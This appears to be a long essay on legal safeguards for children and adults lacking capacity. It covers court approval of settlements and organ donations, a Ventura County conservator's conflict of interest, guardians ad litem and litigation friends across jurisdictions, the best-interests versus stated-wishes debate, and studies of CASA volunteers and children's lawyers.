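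Dunhill went to court in 2003 with a barrister, a trainee solicitor and a mental health advocate, and none of them prevented the settlement. Her case exposes a weakness in a rule that applies only to people who lack capacity, because somebody first has to raise the question of capacity. The Civil Justice Council's *The Procedure for Determining Mental Capacity in Civil Proceedings* (2024) criticises the civil rules for having no procedure for deciding whether someone lacks capacity. More than 20 years earlier, the Court of Appeal had recommended that the rule-makers consider this. The council, which advises the government and judges on civil justice, found that judges and lawyers had been improvising in the meantime.

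Defendants now sometimes seek court approval of a settlement as a precaution when the claimant's capacity is in doubt. Judges have granted it where both sides asked and the claimant's lawyers supported the settlement. In *David Forsyth v Craig Howson & Anor*, Judge Evans (2025) refused an insurer's request for approval that the claimant did not want. The claimant, a cyclist with a brain injury, had accepted £250,000 against his lawyers' advice, and the insurer feared that a later finding of incapacity would undo the settlement. The medical experts agreed that he could conduct his case but disagreed about whether he could manage a large sum.

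Evans declined to impose a protection on a capable man who did not want it. She also had no favourable opinion from his own barrister, and she would not accept one from the insurer's barrister, who had not seen the claimant's confidential advice. Her reasoning suggests that an approval hearing cannot work properly without someone who knows the weaknesses of the dependent person's case and has a duty to explain them honestly.

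### When a child or an adult could save a relative

Parents normally consent to their child's medical treatment without asking a judge. Organ donation is different because the operation does nothing for the donor's health, and a parent who consents for one child may be trying to save another. Removing a kidney is also irreversible, whereas a court can reopen a bad settlement.

*Strunk v Strunk*, decided by Kentucky's highest court in 1969, concerned Tommy Strunk, who was 28 and dying of kidney disease. Doctors tested his family and found only one suitable donor, his brother Jerry, who was 27, lived in a state institution and had a mental age of about six. Their mother asked a court to authorise the transplant. Jerry's guardian ad litem objected that the state had no power to allow it.

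The court approved the operation by four votes to three. It relied on an old doctrine called substituted judgment, under which a judge tries to decide as the dependent person would if able. It also relied on evidence that Jerry would benefit. He was emotionally dependent on Tommy, and a psychiatrist thought Tommy's death would affect him very badly. The state's mental health department supported the transplant because it saw Tommy as Jerry's main link with the family. The majority accepted that losing Tommy would harm Jerry more than losing a kidney would.

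The dissenting judges doubted that anyone could predict this. They would have required conclusive proof of a significant benefit to Jerry, and noted that the transplant might fail, in which case he would have lost both a kidney and his brother. Their objection is strong, but it is hard to imagine evidence that could have met their standard, so in practice they would have forbidden almost all such donations.

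The Illinois Supreme Court was stricter in *Curran v Bosze* (1990). Jean Pierre Bosze, aged 12, had leukaemia and needed a bone marrow transplant. His father wanted to test his three-year-old twins, Jean Pierre's half-siblings, and use their marrow if it matched. The twins lived with their mother, Nancy Curran, who had sole custody and refused. The twins had met Jean Pierre twice.

The court held that substituted judgment made no sense for three-year-olds, because they had never held views from which a judge could infer what they would have wanted. It asked instead whether donation would be in the twins' best interests, and set three conditions. The consenting parent must know the risks and benefits, the donor's carers must be able to give emotional support, and the donor must already have a close relationship with the patient. The last two conditions were not met, so the court refused.

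In both cases the donor would not benefit physically, so the benefit had to come through a relationship. Uncomfortably, this rule allows bone marrow to be taken from a child who loves a sick brother but not from one who barely knows him. It is still better than weighing the patient's life against the donor's discomfort, because the patient's life would nearly always outweigh the discomfort and the donor's interests would hardly count. The Wisconsin Supreme Court applied similar reasoning in 1975 when it refused to let a man with schizophrenia donate a kidney to his sister, because he had not consented and nobody had shown that he would benefit.

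The evidence of closeness, however, tends to come from people who want the transplant. Mrs Strunk was the mother of both donor and patient, and Mr Bosze was the father of all three children. Nancy Curran had no such divided loyalty, though she had a quarrel with the father. The judges in these cases heard from someone who opposed the operation. Where a family agrees, the court hears no opposing case unless it appoints someone to make one, or an independent assessor interviews the donor.

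### Sterilisation and Marion's case

The High Court of Australia considered sterilisation in 1992, in a decision usually called *Marion's case* after the girl's pseudonym. Marion was 14 and had a severe intellectual disability, deafness and epilepsy. Her parents wanted doctors to remove her womb and ovaries. They said this would prevent pregnancy and stop periods and hormonal changes that she could not understand and that affected her behaviour. A lower court had ruled that parents could consent to this without court approval, and the Northern Territory's health department appealed.

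The majority held that parents could not authorise such an operation without a court's approval unless it was a by-product of treating a disease, as when a womb is removed because of cancer. They gave three main reasons: the operation is major and irreversible, there is a considerable risk of misjudging the child's present or future capacity or her best interests, and the consequences of a mistake are especially grave. The judges also recognised that the family's interests could conflict with the girl's. Someone who cares for a disabled teenager every day legitimately wants that work to become easier, and can sincerely confuse this with what is good for her.

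Under the High Court's test, sterilisation must be in the child's best interests and a last resort, after other methods have failed or when they clearly would not work. The High Court left the decision about Marion's operation to the Family Court of Australia, which later authorised it. Justice Brennan, dissenting, thought that neither parents nor courts should have the power to authorise sterilisation for non-medical reasons. He doubted that "best interests" gave judges a firm standard, since two people can agree on every fact about a girl's life and still disagree about what is best for her.

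The requirement to seek approval may have had a limited effect on what doctors did. In *The Sterilisation of Girls and Young Women in Australia* (1997), Susan Brady and Sonia Grover reported that courts and tribunals had authorised 17 sterilisations of girls since the ruling. National health insurance records for the same period pointed to at least 1,045 operations. Many of these were probably for medical conditions and needed no approval. But if even one in 20 did need it, about 52 girls should have had a hearing, roughly three times the number of authorised sterilisations.

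### Do judges approve almost everything?

The main objection to court approval is that it may be a formality. The judge depends on papers that the representative has chosen and often hears from nobody who opposes the plan. In a settlement hearing, both sides want the judge to agree. A barrister's note on the English rules, Deka Chambers' *Changes to Part 21* (2023), suggests that judges have so many cases that counsel's advice becomes an important guide to the likely result.

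Reliable data on approval rates are scarce. In England, the Civil Justice Council found that the courts service does not appear to record the number of litigation friends in the civil courts. This makes it difficult to work out how many settlements need a judge's approval, let alone how many are refused it.

Even a precise approval rate would not settle the argument, because supporters reply that having to apply deters bad proposals. Suppose representatives want to make 100 settlements, 20 of them bad. If judges approve nearly anything, all 100 may come to court and judges refuse only two of the bad ones. The approval rate is then 98%, and 18 people end up with a bad settlement. If the prospect of a hearing instead persuades people to drop or improve 18 of the bad ones, the other 82 proposals reach a judge unchanged, and the judge refuses the two that are bad. The approval rate is again about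 98%, but nobody ends up with a bad settlement.

*Forsyth* illustrates how the need for court approval can deter low settlements. The cyclist's barrister would not have recommended anything below £275,000 in an approval hearing, and would also have wanted provisional damages, which allow a claimant to return to court if a specified condition develops later. The neurologists put the cyclist's risk of epilepsy at 7% to 8%. Because he had capacity, he could ignore this advice and take £250,000. A litigation friend would have had to explain to a judge why the barrister opposed the settlement, and Evans thought there was a significant risk that the judge would have refused to approve it.

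This is one case, but the incentives are plausible. A barrister who must give a judge written reasons has a professional reputation to protect, and an insurer that wants a binding settlement must offer enough for the court to approve it. These incentives are weaker where a representative can act first and seek approval afterwards, or has learned that the judge will not question the reasons closely.

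### A conservator who hired her husband

Court approval can fail as a safeguard, as a case in Ventura County shows. *She directed $2.7 million from her elderly clients to her husband’s company* (2026), an investigation by the Californian news organisation CalMatters, examined the work of Angelique Friend, a professional conservator. Friend often hired her husband, David Esquibias, as her lawyer, and his company, Townsgate In-Home Services, to care for her clients. Her clients paid for both, as well as for Friend's own services. In the six cases CalMatters reviewed, the couple received about $3 million between 2019 and 2025, of which $2.7 million went to Townsgate. Judge Roger Lund approved the payments.

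California's court rules forbid conservators from hiring relatives for a fee when other options are reasonably available. A conservator who does so must fully disclose the relationship, and the terms must be in the client's best interests compared with what independent providers offer. Friend says she disclosed the connection and complied with the law, but CalMatters found at least two instances in which she had not told the court that her husband owned the company.

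Even disclosure would not have been enough, because the rule also calls for a comparison. In a 2022 transcript, Lund answered a family's objection by saying he recalled hearing that Townsgate tended to charge the market rate or slightly less, and that this was sufficient for the court.

A care company can charge a fair hourly rate and still bill for more hours than the client needs. Suppose it charges $35 an hour when its competitors charge $36. Eight hours of care a day costs $8,400 over a 30-day month, and round-the-clock care costs $25,200. A conservator whose husband owns the company has a reason to choose the longer hours, and comparing hourly rates will not reveal whether they are needed. This does not show that Friend bought unnecessary care. Several of her clients had dementia, and the son of one told CalMatters he was happy that his mother could spend her last days at home.

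The case of Grace Brown shows why the timing of approval matters. Brown had $1.1 million when Friend became her conservator. Between 2020 and 2023, Friend paid Townsgate $873,000 from her account. In a provisional ruling in January 2024, Lund noted that Friend had paid at least $583,000 of this without prior approval, severely depleting Brown's funds, and said he wanted to discuss making Friend repay her. After the hearing he approved the charges, and there is no transcript showing why.

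If a judge refuses permission in advance, the conservator only has to look for another care company. Refusing three years later is much harder, even if the conflict of interest is identical, because the judge has to take back money for care that workers have already provided. A conservator who knows this has less reason to ask first. CalMatters found at least three cases in which Lund had criticised Friend for hiring Townsgate without prior approval.

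The clients had their own lawyers, but CalMatters found no record of any of those lawyers objecting to the conflict. Robert Baskin, whose firm represented at least two clients who paid Townsgate, said he saw nothing wrong with an arrangement that Friend had disclosed and the court had approved. He said the company had done an outstanding job at a reduced rate. According to property records, Baskin's family trust lent Friend $1 million in 2018. He declined to comment on the loan. Relatives complained without result to the court and to the state bureau that licenses professional fiduciaries.

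Another Californian case suggests that some judges do not check even simple figures. According to CalMatters, a judge approved a financial report in which the fiduciary had left the column for cheque numbers blank. Prosecutors allege that the fiduciary had written himself 19 cheques, worth $670,000, from the client's accounts. He has pleaded not guilty.

In Ventura County, a new judge, Gilbert Romero, took over Friend's cases and read the same rules differently. The Ventura County Superior Court's notes of 17 March 2026, *In The Matter of Brenna Nichol Clark* (2026), confirm that Friend had hired her husband as her lawyer and told the court they were married. But she had offered no evidence that his terms were better for the client than another lawyer's. The court had previously let the separate conservator responsible for Clark's personal care waive the conflict. Romero decided that only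 the conservator of Clark's property had that authority, and that Friend, who held that role, could not waive a conflict she had created herself.

Romero also noticed that in January he had approved $9,517.50 of Esquibias's fees without considering a statute that bars paying a conservator's spouse for legal work unless the court finds that the payment benefits the client. He reopened that decision. In a follow-up, CalMatters (2026) reported that he ruled that Friend had broken the rules in three cases, blocked her husband's fees in them, and ordered her to stop hiring her husband and Townsgate. Friend has replaced both, but says it is wrong to apply a new view retroactively to arrangements that she disclosed and a court approved.

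Her complaint has some merit, since people ask a judge so that they can rely on the answer. It also shows how a careless approval harms the dependent person. Romero said he could reconsider only the approvals he had signed himself, which left years of Lund's orders in place.

The court treated one of Friend's trusts differently. She had paid Townsgate $1.1 million from it between 2021 and 2025. Trusts of this kind do not normally come before a judge unless someone contests them. When the beneficiaries did, the Ventura County Superior Court said in its notes, *In re the Mettler Revocable Living Trust Dated June 14 2004* (2026), that the payments appeared to breach Friend's duty and that she had to show they were fair. She argues she has no interest in the company and did not benefit. Romero suspended her as trustee, and the beneficiaries are seeking repayment. They can pursue payments going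 back to 2021 partly because no judge had approved those payments.

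## Substitute representatives for one case or transaction

In ancient Rome, a guardian's main task was to authorise the legal acts of a child, or of an adult woman, since Roman law put many women under guardianship too. A guardian could not do this in a lawsuit between himself and his ward, so the praetor, the magistrate in charge of the city's courts, appointed another guardian for that case. When the jurist Gaius described the practice in the second century AD, lawyers disagreed about whether it still existed, because the old form of lawsuit it belonged to had largely disappeared.

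Later Roman lawyers applied the same idea to contracts. A guardian could buy something from a child if a second guardian authorised the sale. But the contract had no effect if the second guardian was the buyer's son and still under his father's legal control, evidently because a substitute is of little use if he answers to the person he replaces.

A substitute can do more than a judge asked to approve a finished deal. When the widow in the earlier example divides the estate with her child, a judge sees her valuation of 400,000. A substitute acting for the child can order a second valuation, bargain, or refuse to sign. In an injury claim, any settlement the substitute reaches still needs the court's approval.

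### The modern roles

Under rule 17(c) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a child or incompetent adult without an appointed representative can sue through a guardian ad litem, whom the judge appoints, or a "next friend", who comes forward without being appointed. The US Supreme Court held in a 1990 death penalty case that a next friend must explain why the person cannot act alone and must be truly dedicated to that person's best interests. If a child or incompetent adult has no representative, the judge must appoint a guardian ad litem or make another suitable order. Judges also appoint a guardian ad litem when the usual guardian has a conflict of interest, although rule 17(c) does not mention such conflicts.

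Other countries have similar roles under different names.

| Role | When it is needed | Who checks for conflicts | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian ad litem (US federal courts) | A child or incompetent adult has no suitable representative in the case | The judge | With the case |
| Litigation friend (England and Wales) | A child, or an adult who lacks capacity to conduct the case, is a party | The candidate signs a certificate, or the judge examines evidence | At 18 for a child, by court order for an adult |
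| Curator ad litem (Scotland) | A party cannot protect their own interests in the case | The court, which usually appoints a solicitor | With the case |
| Supplementary guardian or custodian (Germany) | The law bars the usual representative from one matter | The court | When the matter is finished |
| Special representative (Japan) | A parent's interests conflict with a child's, or two children's interests conflict | The family court | When the transaction is finished |

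The German and Japanese substitutes can sign contracts as well as act in court. This matters for the widow's child, who needs someone to negotiate over a house and may never be in a lawsuit.

### From appointment to discharge

If a father in England crashes his car and injures his eight-year-old daughter, he cannot run her case because her claim is against him. Until she has a litigation friend, her side can issue and serve the claim but can do little else without the court's permission. Under the Ministry of Justice rules, any other step has no effect unless the court orders otherwise. The father's insurer also has reason to want a litigation friend appointed, since a hearing it won without one might have no effect.

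The girl's aunt can take the role without a hearing. She certifies that she has no opposing interest, can conduct the case fairly and competently, and will pay any legal costs that the court orders the girl to pay. She can reclaim those costs from any assets the girl has. She must also send the certificate to a parent or guardian, which is an odd safeguard here if that person is the father.

If no relative volunteers, anyone who wants the role or any party to the case can apply to the court. The applicant must produce evidence on the same points, and the judge must be satisfied by it before making the appointment. When the child is the defendant and has no representative, the person suing must apply before taking the case further. This lets a child's opponent propose the child's representative, although the judge can appoint someone else. Roman law was more cautious, because a creditor who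 wanted to sue a child first had to ask the child's relatives or friends to request a guardian, and could go to the provincial governor only if they did nothing.

The English rules have a gap where an adult already has a deputy. A deputy whose powers include conducting the case is entitled to be the litigation friend and only has to file a copy of the court order that gives those powers. The deputy does not have to certify that they have no conflict of interest. The court can bar or replace a litigation friend, but someone normally has to apply with evidence, and the deputy is often the person best placed to know about the conflict.

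In Germany, parents must tell the family court promptly when their child needs a supplementary guardian. Japanese parents have a similar duty, but if two children's interests conflict with each other but not with the parent's, the code published by Japanese Law Translation requires a special representative for just one of them. The parent can go on acting for the other child, and is then bargaining against the first. A parent who favours one child could represent that child and leave the other to the special representative.

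The aunt can instruct lawyers and decide whether to reject an offer, but the father keeps all his other powers over the girl.

Paying for substitutes can be difficult. An English litigation friend can recover reasonable costs and expenses from the money the child wins. If the child receives £5,000 or less, the total is normally limited to a quarter of the award, though a judge can allow up to half. If the court appoints the Official Solicitor, a public official who acts when nobody else suitable is available, its order must provide for payment of the charges. The promise to pay the other side's costs may also deter relatives. English law protects most injury claimants from such costs, but an aunt who brought a land claim for her niece could risk her own savings.

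The aunt's role as litigation friend ends automatically when the girl turns eighteen. If the person represented is an adult who recovers capacity, the role continues until a judge ends it, and the adult, the litigation friend or another party can apply for that. A man who has recovered from a brain injury may have to ask a court for control of his own lawsuit. The rule avoids arguments about the exact day he recovered, but having to ask takes away some of his dignity.

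### Florida's duty to seek the guardian's removal

The substitute's narrow authority creates a problem after the case ends, because the original representative may stay in place. In the earlier divorce example, the husband of the woman with dementia may remain her guardian, in charge of her money and medical care, even after a guardian ad litem has represented her.

The Florida Senate's *Actions by and against guardian or ward* (2014) requires a court to appoint a guardian ad litem for any litigation between a guardian and the dependent person, or in which their interests are opposed. If there is a conflict of interest, the guardian ad litem must also petition the court to remove the guardian. The wife's substitute would therefore have to ask the court to remove her husband as guardian, as well as handle her side of the divorce.

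This makes good use of what the substitute learns. A substitute who has read the bank statements for a lawsuit may be the first outsider to understand how the guardian has been managing the dependent person's affairs, and the dependent person can seldom file the petition alone.

But the statute gives the guardian ad litem no discretion over whether to seek a guardian's removal. Suppose a daughter has cared well for her father for ten years, and both of them then inherit from her mother and disagree in court about the will. The guardian ad litem must seek the daughter's removal, even if the father adores her and the dispute concerns a single painting. The court can refuse, but only after everyone has paid for another hearing. The duty also gives guardians who know about it a reason not to disclose a conflict. It would probably work better to require the guardian ad litem to report on whether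 removal is justified, and to petition for it only if the conflict is likely to continue or the guardian has misbehaved.

### Best interests or stated wishes

The main disagreement about substitutes is whether they should argue for the person's best interests or stated wishes. A man with early dementia may want to stay in his own house, while his representative thinks he would be safer in a care home. A substitute who follows best interests tells the judge that he should move, while one who follows stated wishes argues for him to stay, as a lawyer would for any other client.

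A New Hampshire case shows the danger of the first approach. Phyllis Henderson asked a court to make her guardian of her 31-year-old son, Jason, and the court appointed a lawyer for him. Jason told the lawyer that the accusations in his mother's petition were defamatory and asked why anyone was raising a psychiatric examination. The lawyer reported that without a complete evaluation it was impossible to know whether he was incompetent, but concluded that it seemed reasonable to appoint his mother. The New Hampshire Supreme Court reversed the guardianship in a 2003 judgment published by FindLaw. It held that the lawyer had in effect acted as a guardian ad litem, so Jason had gone through the whole hearing without a lawyer to fight the petition, which was his right.

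Legislators are partly to blame for the confusion. Crowe (2018), in *Statutory Provisions For Guardians ad Litem*, compared the guardianship statutes of all the American states and the District of Columbia. Most separated the two roles, with an attorney arguing for the adult's wishes and a guardian ad litem for the adult's best interests. Five states blurred the distinction. In Idaho, New Mexico and South Carolina, the attorney appointed for the adult also had the duties of a guardian ad litem, and in Alabama the court could add those duties. Delaware's statute required the attorney to act as if hired by the adult, but also to file a recommendation with the court. Nearly a third of the states that used guardians ad litem listed no duties for them.

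North Carolina combined the roles more openly. *The Role and Responsibilities of Court-Appointed Lawyers in Guardianship Proceedings* (Saxon, 2005) describes the state's 2003 amendments. The guardian ad litem, who must be a lawyer, has to visit the adult, make every reasonable effort to learn the adult's wishes and present them to the court. The lawyer may then recommend something different if that would be in the adult's best interests. The judge therefore hears what the adult wants, but is likely to give more weight to the lawyer's own recommendation when the two conflict.

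Supporters of the best-interests approach argue that the person has a substitute representative because they may be unable to judge the matter themselves. A seven-year-old, for example, may want to return to a violent father. This objection is especially strong when the usual representative has a conflict of interest, because the representative may have shaped the person's wishes. If the woman with dementia tells her lawyer that her husband should keep the house, she may mean it, or she may be afraid of what will happen when they get home.

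The opposing argument is that the judge has to decide what is best, and judges decide better when they hear both sides. A substitute who forms a view after two short visits and presents it as the dependent person's case deprives the judge of the opposing side. The person may also stop confiding in someone who could use the conversation against them. QIC-ChildRep's *Children's Justice*, from a University of Michigan project on lawyers for children, adds a fairness argument. Adults who face losing their liberty get a lawyer whether or not the lawyer improves the result, and a child the state may take from home has comparable interests at stake.

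Disability-rights advocates go further, relying on article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006). It says that people with disabilities have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and that governments must give them access to the support they need to use it. Safeguards must respect the person's "rights, will and preferences" and be free of conflicts of interest and undue influence. In 2014 the UN committee that monitors the convention concluded that governments should replace systems in which others decide for disabled adults with systems that support those adults in making their own decisions. If serious efforts fail to establish what an adult wants, the committee said, representatives should follow the best interpretation of that adult's will and preferences rather than an outsider's view of their best interests.

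On this view, a substitute who argues against a disabled man's wishes repeats the discrimination that the convention is meant to end, because other adults may make foolish decisions about their houses without anyone appointing a lawyer to argue against them.

Several governments do not accept the committee's reading. Canada and Australia ratified the convention with declarations that they understood it to permit substitute decision-making in some circumstances. The United States has signed the convention but not ratified it. The committee's reading also faces practical objections. A woman in a manic episode may insist on giving away her savings after telling her family for years never to let her do that. Her will and her present preference then conflict, and someone has to choose between them. An unconscious man has no present wishes, and the person interpreting what he would have wanted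 may be a son who expects to inherit.

These objections do not really support letting the substitute argue for the person's best interests from the start. The manic woman's substitute can tell the judge about her earlier instructions as well as her present demand. A lawyer for the woman in the divorce can speak to her away from her husband, explain what she would lose, and ask her again a week later what she wants. If she still wants him to have the house, the judge should hear that from someone on her side.

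Some systems provide both a lawyer and a guardian ad litem. New Hampshire gives the adult an unconditional right to a lawyer and lets the court add a guardian ad litem. In a 1989 decision summarised by the Wisconsin Legislature, the state's Court of Appeals held that a child's lawyer must be free to argue for the child's wishes even if the child's guardian ad litem disagrees. Crowe notes that the uniform guardianship act of 2017 bars one person from being both guardian ad litem and attorney for the same adult. An attorney who cannot find out what the adult wants must argue for the least restrictive form of care.

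Appointing two substitutes costs more than appointing one, and the extra expense is hard to justify in a dispute over a few thousand dollars. A second substitute makes sense when someone could lose their home, their children or most of their legal rights. If there is only one, the better default is for the substitute to argue for the wishes of anyone who can express them, and for the judge to obtain a separate report on the risks.

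In court, a substitute can present the child's wishes and leave the decision to a judge. But when a special representative divides an estate, they have to accept or reject the mother's offer themselves. A six-year-old's wish to give their mother everything is not a useful instruction, so the representative has to use their own judgment and should at least get the house valued.

### Conflicts in the substitute's own position

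The representative being replaced often suggests the substitute. Japan's application form lets the parent propose a candidate, who may well be an uncle, aunt or grandparent. A relative costs little and knows the child. But a widow's brother may not want to ask his grieving sister whether her valuation is too low, especially if he sees her often. German law does not let parents name the supplementary guardian, although they can name a guardian for their child in a will. Roman jurists told magistrates to be especially careful not to appoint people who sought the job or offered bribes for it.

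Letting judges choose the representative creates a different dependence. A lawyer whose income comes from court appointments needs the judge to keep making them, and may hesitate to oppose the judge's usual approach or to bill for a thorough investigation. If a lawyer receives 30 appointments a year from one judge, at $1,000 each, an objection that annoys the judge could put $30,000 a year at risk, for one client who will never hire the lawyer again.

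In Minnesota, the judge orders the appointment of a guardian ad litem, but a district manager or the manager's designee picks the person. The guardian therefore depends on the manager for selection rather than on the judge who decides the case. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 903. Appointment of Guardian Ad Litem* also bars anyone who started a child protection case, or that person's agent, from becoming the child's guardian ad litem in it. The state's guardians ad litem may not act as mediator, custody evaluator or the child's attorney in the same case.

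Private conversations between a representative and the judge are another risk, because the other parties cannot correct claims they have not heard. Alabama's state bar forbids guardians ad litem from discussing the substance of a case with the trial judge without the other parties, according to NACC's *State Ethics Opinions Related to Dependency Legal Representation* (2026), a survey by an American association of children's lawyers.

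Lawyers can also profit from what they recommend. The Illinois State Bar Association considered a case in which an insurer had agreed on a settlement with an injured child's parents. The court appointed a local injury lawyer as guardian ad litem to examine the offer, and he advised that it was not in the child's best interests. The association's *Professional Conduct Advisory Opinion 95-03* (1995) concluded that he could then represent the child in the injury lawsuit, though he had to avoid conflicts arising from it.

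Suppose the offer was 30,000 and the lawyer would take a third of anything he won. If he won 60,000, he would earn 20,000 and the child would keep 40,000, 10,000 more than the offer. If he won 36,000, he would still earn 12,000, but the child would keep only 24,000. A guardian ad litem who approves the original offer earns only the fee for reviewing it. The lawyer may have been right that the offer was too low, but a court could easily avoid doubt about his motive by giving the lawsuit to another lawyer.

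The Washington State Bar Association considered a similar question about a lawyer who was both guardian ad litem and guardian of the same person's estate. Its *Advisory Opinion* (1993) suggested that being guardian ad litem and guardian of the person at once may be inconsistent, but concluded that the lawyer had to continue in both roles if a court ordered it.

A dependent person who is poorly represented may have no claim for compensation. American courts often give guardians ad litem immunity from suits over their work, on the theory that they assist the judge. In *Paige K.B. v. Molepske* (1998), the Wisconsin Supreme Court applied this immunity to a negligence claim over a guardian ad litem's work in a custody case. Without immunity, disappointed parents could sue whenever they lost, and fewer people would agree to serve. New Mexico's highest court limited the immunity in *Collins v. Tabet*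 (1991), which concerned a guardian ad litem in the settlement of a child's injury claim. He was immune if he had been reporting to the court, but not if he had been acting as the child's advocate. This seems the better rule, since a child whose advocate is careless needs a remedy as much as any other client.

### Volunteers in Texas

Most research on substitutes concerns American child protection cases. The parents are defending themselves against accusations of abuse or neglect, so they cannot speak for the child, and neither can the agency that wants to remove the child. Federal law requires a representative for the child, but that person need not be a lawyer. Many courts use a Court Appointed Special Advocate (CASA), a trained volunteer who gets to know the child and tells the judge what would be best for the child.

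*The effect of CASA on child welfare permanency outcomes*, by Cynthia Osborne and colleagues in Texas, is the largest study of these volunteers and covered 31,754 foster children. Children with a volunteer had lower odds than those without one of achieving permanency, which means leaving foster care for a lasting home with parents, adopters or a permanent guardian. They were less likely to return to their parents. If they did not return, they were more likely to be adopted. If they were not adopted either, they were less likely to go to a relative as permanent guardian.

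Courts do not assign volunteers at random, so this could produce such a result even if the volunteers made no difference. In a hypothetical group of 200 children, 100 have serious cases and 100 have milder ones. With or without a volunteer, 30% of the children with serious cases and 70% of those with milder ones will go home. If 80 of the serious cases and 20 of the milder ones get volunteers, 38% of the children with volunteers will go home, compared with 62% of those without, and the volunteers will appear to have done great harm.

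Osborne's team corrected for this by weighting the children. In the example, a mild case with a volunteer would count five times, because only one in five mild cases got one, and a serious case with a volunteer would count 1.25 times. After weighting, half of each group goes home and the false effect disappears. This works only for differences that appear in the records. If a judge asks for a volunteer because a mother seemed drunk at a hearing, and nobody enters that in the database, weighting can't correct for it.

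*Who gets a CASA?* (Osborne, Warner-Doe and Lawson, 2019) examined how children were selected for a CASA volunteer among 32,349 Texas foster children. National CASA/GAL, the volunteers' national association, cites it when stating that volunteers tend to serve the most complex and severe cases. Kathleen LaValle, head of the Dallas programme, objected that the study of outcomes had a flawed method and drew general conclusions from small differences. She also pointed out that judges, not volunteers, decide where children go.

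She has an obvious interest in defending the programme, but its critics are not neutral either. NCCPR (2019), a campaign group that opposes needless removals of children, reports that the Texas CASA organisation commissioned and paid for the study and chose the researchers. If so, this makes the negative result more credible, since the sponsor had good reason to want a favourable one.

The study makes it hard to believe that volunteers greatly improve permanency, though it does not prove that they keep children from their parents. Fewer reunifications are not necessarily bad. If a volunteer noticed that a home was still dangerous, keeping the child away was the right decision, even though it counts as a failure in permanency figures.

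### Lawyers in Washington and Georgia

The best-designed study of children's lawyers, *Evaluation of the QIC-ChildRep Best Practices Model Training for Attorneys Representing Children* (Orlebeke, Zhou and colleagues, 2016), followed 264 lawyers who represented 4,274 children. The researchers randomly chose which lawyers in each local court area would be trained, and asked court staff to alternate between trained and untrained lawyers when appointing them to children. The trained group attended a two-day course on skills such as assessing the child's safety and understanding the child's world, then had group meetings and individual coaching for about two and a half years.

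Overall, the training made no detectable difference to permanency in either state, and it did not change how often children moved or lived with relatives. In Washington, however, children with trained lawyers were 40% more likely to achieve permanency within six months. If 20 in every 100 children with untrained lawyers did so, about 28 in every 100 with trained lawyers would. Georgia showed no statistically significant gain. The study was too small to detect modest effects, and about half the children had not yet reached a permanent outcome when it ended.

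Every child in the trial had a lawyer, so it cannot show whether having one helps, but its results are relevant to the dispute over wishes. Washington's lawyers were supposed to follow their clients' instructions, but the trained ones reported less agreement between their arguments and the child's wishes than the untrained ones did. QIC-ChildRep suggests that the training may have made lawyers more alert to the effects of trauma on judgment, or better at persuading children to change their position. The trained lawyers may also have been more candid in the survey. The difference could also be due to chance, because the researchers tested 49 opinions and behaviours, and at the usual 5% threshold two or three would appear significant even if the training had no effect.

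A pilot in Washington tested more directly whether a child needs a lawyer. The Washington State Center for Court Research examined the cases of 434 children who received lawyers in two counties between 2017 and 2019, and compared changes there with changes in two counties without the programme. Children with lawyers were about 45% more likely to return to their parents. They also had 30% fewer placements and 65% fewer unplanned school moves, according to Partners for Our Children's *Evaluation of the Washington State Children's Representation Program 2025* (2025). With only four counties, a new judge or staff changes at a local agency could account for part of the difference.

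Higher reunification rates among children with lawyers than among those with volunteers may reflect the instructions each substitute was following more than how well they did the job. Washington's lawyers argue for what the child wants, and many children want to go home, while volunteers argue for what they think is best for the child. When Florida's legislature asked its research office, OPPAGA, to compare lawyers with volunteers, the office found only one study that had done so directly.

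The programme has since expanded to 20 of Washington's 39 counties and had served 3,220 young people by October 2025. The law now provides a lawyer for children aged eight to 17, and for younger children when the state seeks to end their parents' rights. Further expansion is on hold until 2030, and King County, which includes Seattle, is not due to join until 2032. The delay leaves many children without a lawyer, but it also gives researchers several years to compare them with children who have one.

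## Independent reviewers and continuing supervision

Independent reviewers check a representative's work while the representative stays in charge. Some meet the dependent person, while others only read accounts. Most of what a representative does never comes before a court, and even when a court is involved, a guardian ad litem usually leaves when the case ends, and a judge who approves a child's settlement may never hear of that child again. A son who manages his mother's affairs decides which bills to pay, how much care to buy and how often to visit, and he can do all of this badly for years without signing anything unusual.

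### Who checks, and with what powers

| Reviewer | Who appoints them | What they may see | Power over the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court visitor (US states) | The court | Varies by state, but usually includes interviews with the guardian and the adult | Reports to the judge |
| Independent mental capacity advocate (England and Wales) | The hospital or local authority that is making the decision | The person, in private, and relevant health and care records | Reports to the decision-maker, and can challenge the decision |
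| Court of Protection visitor (England and Wales) | The court or the Public Guardian, from an official panel | The person, in private, and relevant health and care records | Reports only |
| Monitoring custodian (Germany) | The custodianship court | Information and accounts from the attorney, and from others if the court allows | Enforces the adult's rights, and can revoke the attorney's power with the court's consent |
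| Supervising guardian (Japan) | The family court | Reports, inventories and the property itself, at any time | Must consent to major transactions |
| Independent assessor for living organ donors (UK) | The Human Tissue Authority accredits them | The donor and the recipient, separately and together | Reports to the authority, which decides |

American courts send visitors to find out whether an adult needs a guardian and sometimes, after the appointment, to check how the guardian is doing. Under the Maine Legislature's *Guardian's report; monitoring of guardianship*, a judge may send a visitor to review the guardian's annual report and investigate anything else about the guardianship. Alaska, by contrast, requires a visitor to review every guardianship every third year, and the guardian must write an extra report whenever the adult asks for one, according to the statute in PocketLaw's *Other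 reports*.

Even a good review can come too late to save a dependent person's money. *Guardianships* (2010), an investigation for the Senate by the US Government Accountability Office, describes an Alaskan veteran with schizophrenia who received an inheritance of $90,000 in 1992. The court made a private company his conservator, and by 1995 the inheritance was gone. In December 1996 the court ordered a visitor to examine the company's work. She found that it had bought mental health support for him at rates 1,500% higher than necessary and that several employees had charged for the same work. The veteran's lawyer eventually negotiated a settlement of $42,500.

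In England and Wales, an independent mental capacity advocate represents a person who lacks capacity and has no family or friends to consult. A hospital or local authority must instruct an advocate before it gives such a person serious medical treatment or arranges a long stay in a care home. This duty normally does not apply if an attorney or deputy can make the decision, so advocates mostly check public bodies. In abuse cases, however, an authority may instruct an advocate even if the person has family.

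Court of Protection visitors check attorneys and deputies. The Public Guardian, who supervises deputies, can send a visitor to see the representative or the dependent person. Some visitors are doctors, who can give an opinion on whether someone understood the power of attorney they signed.

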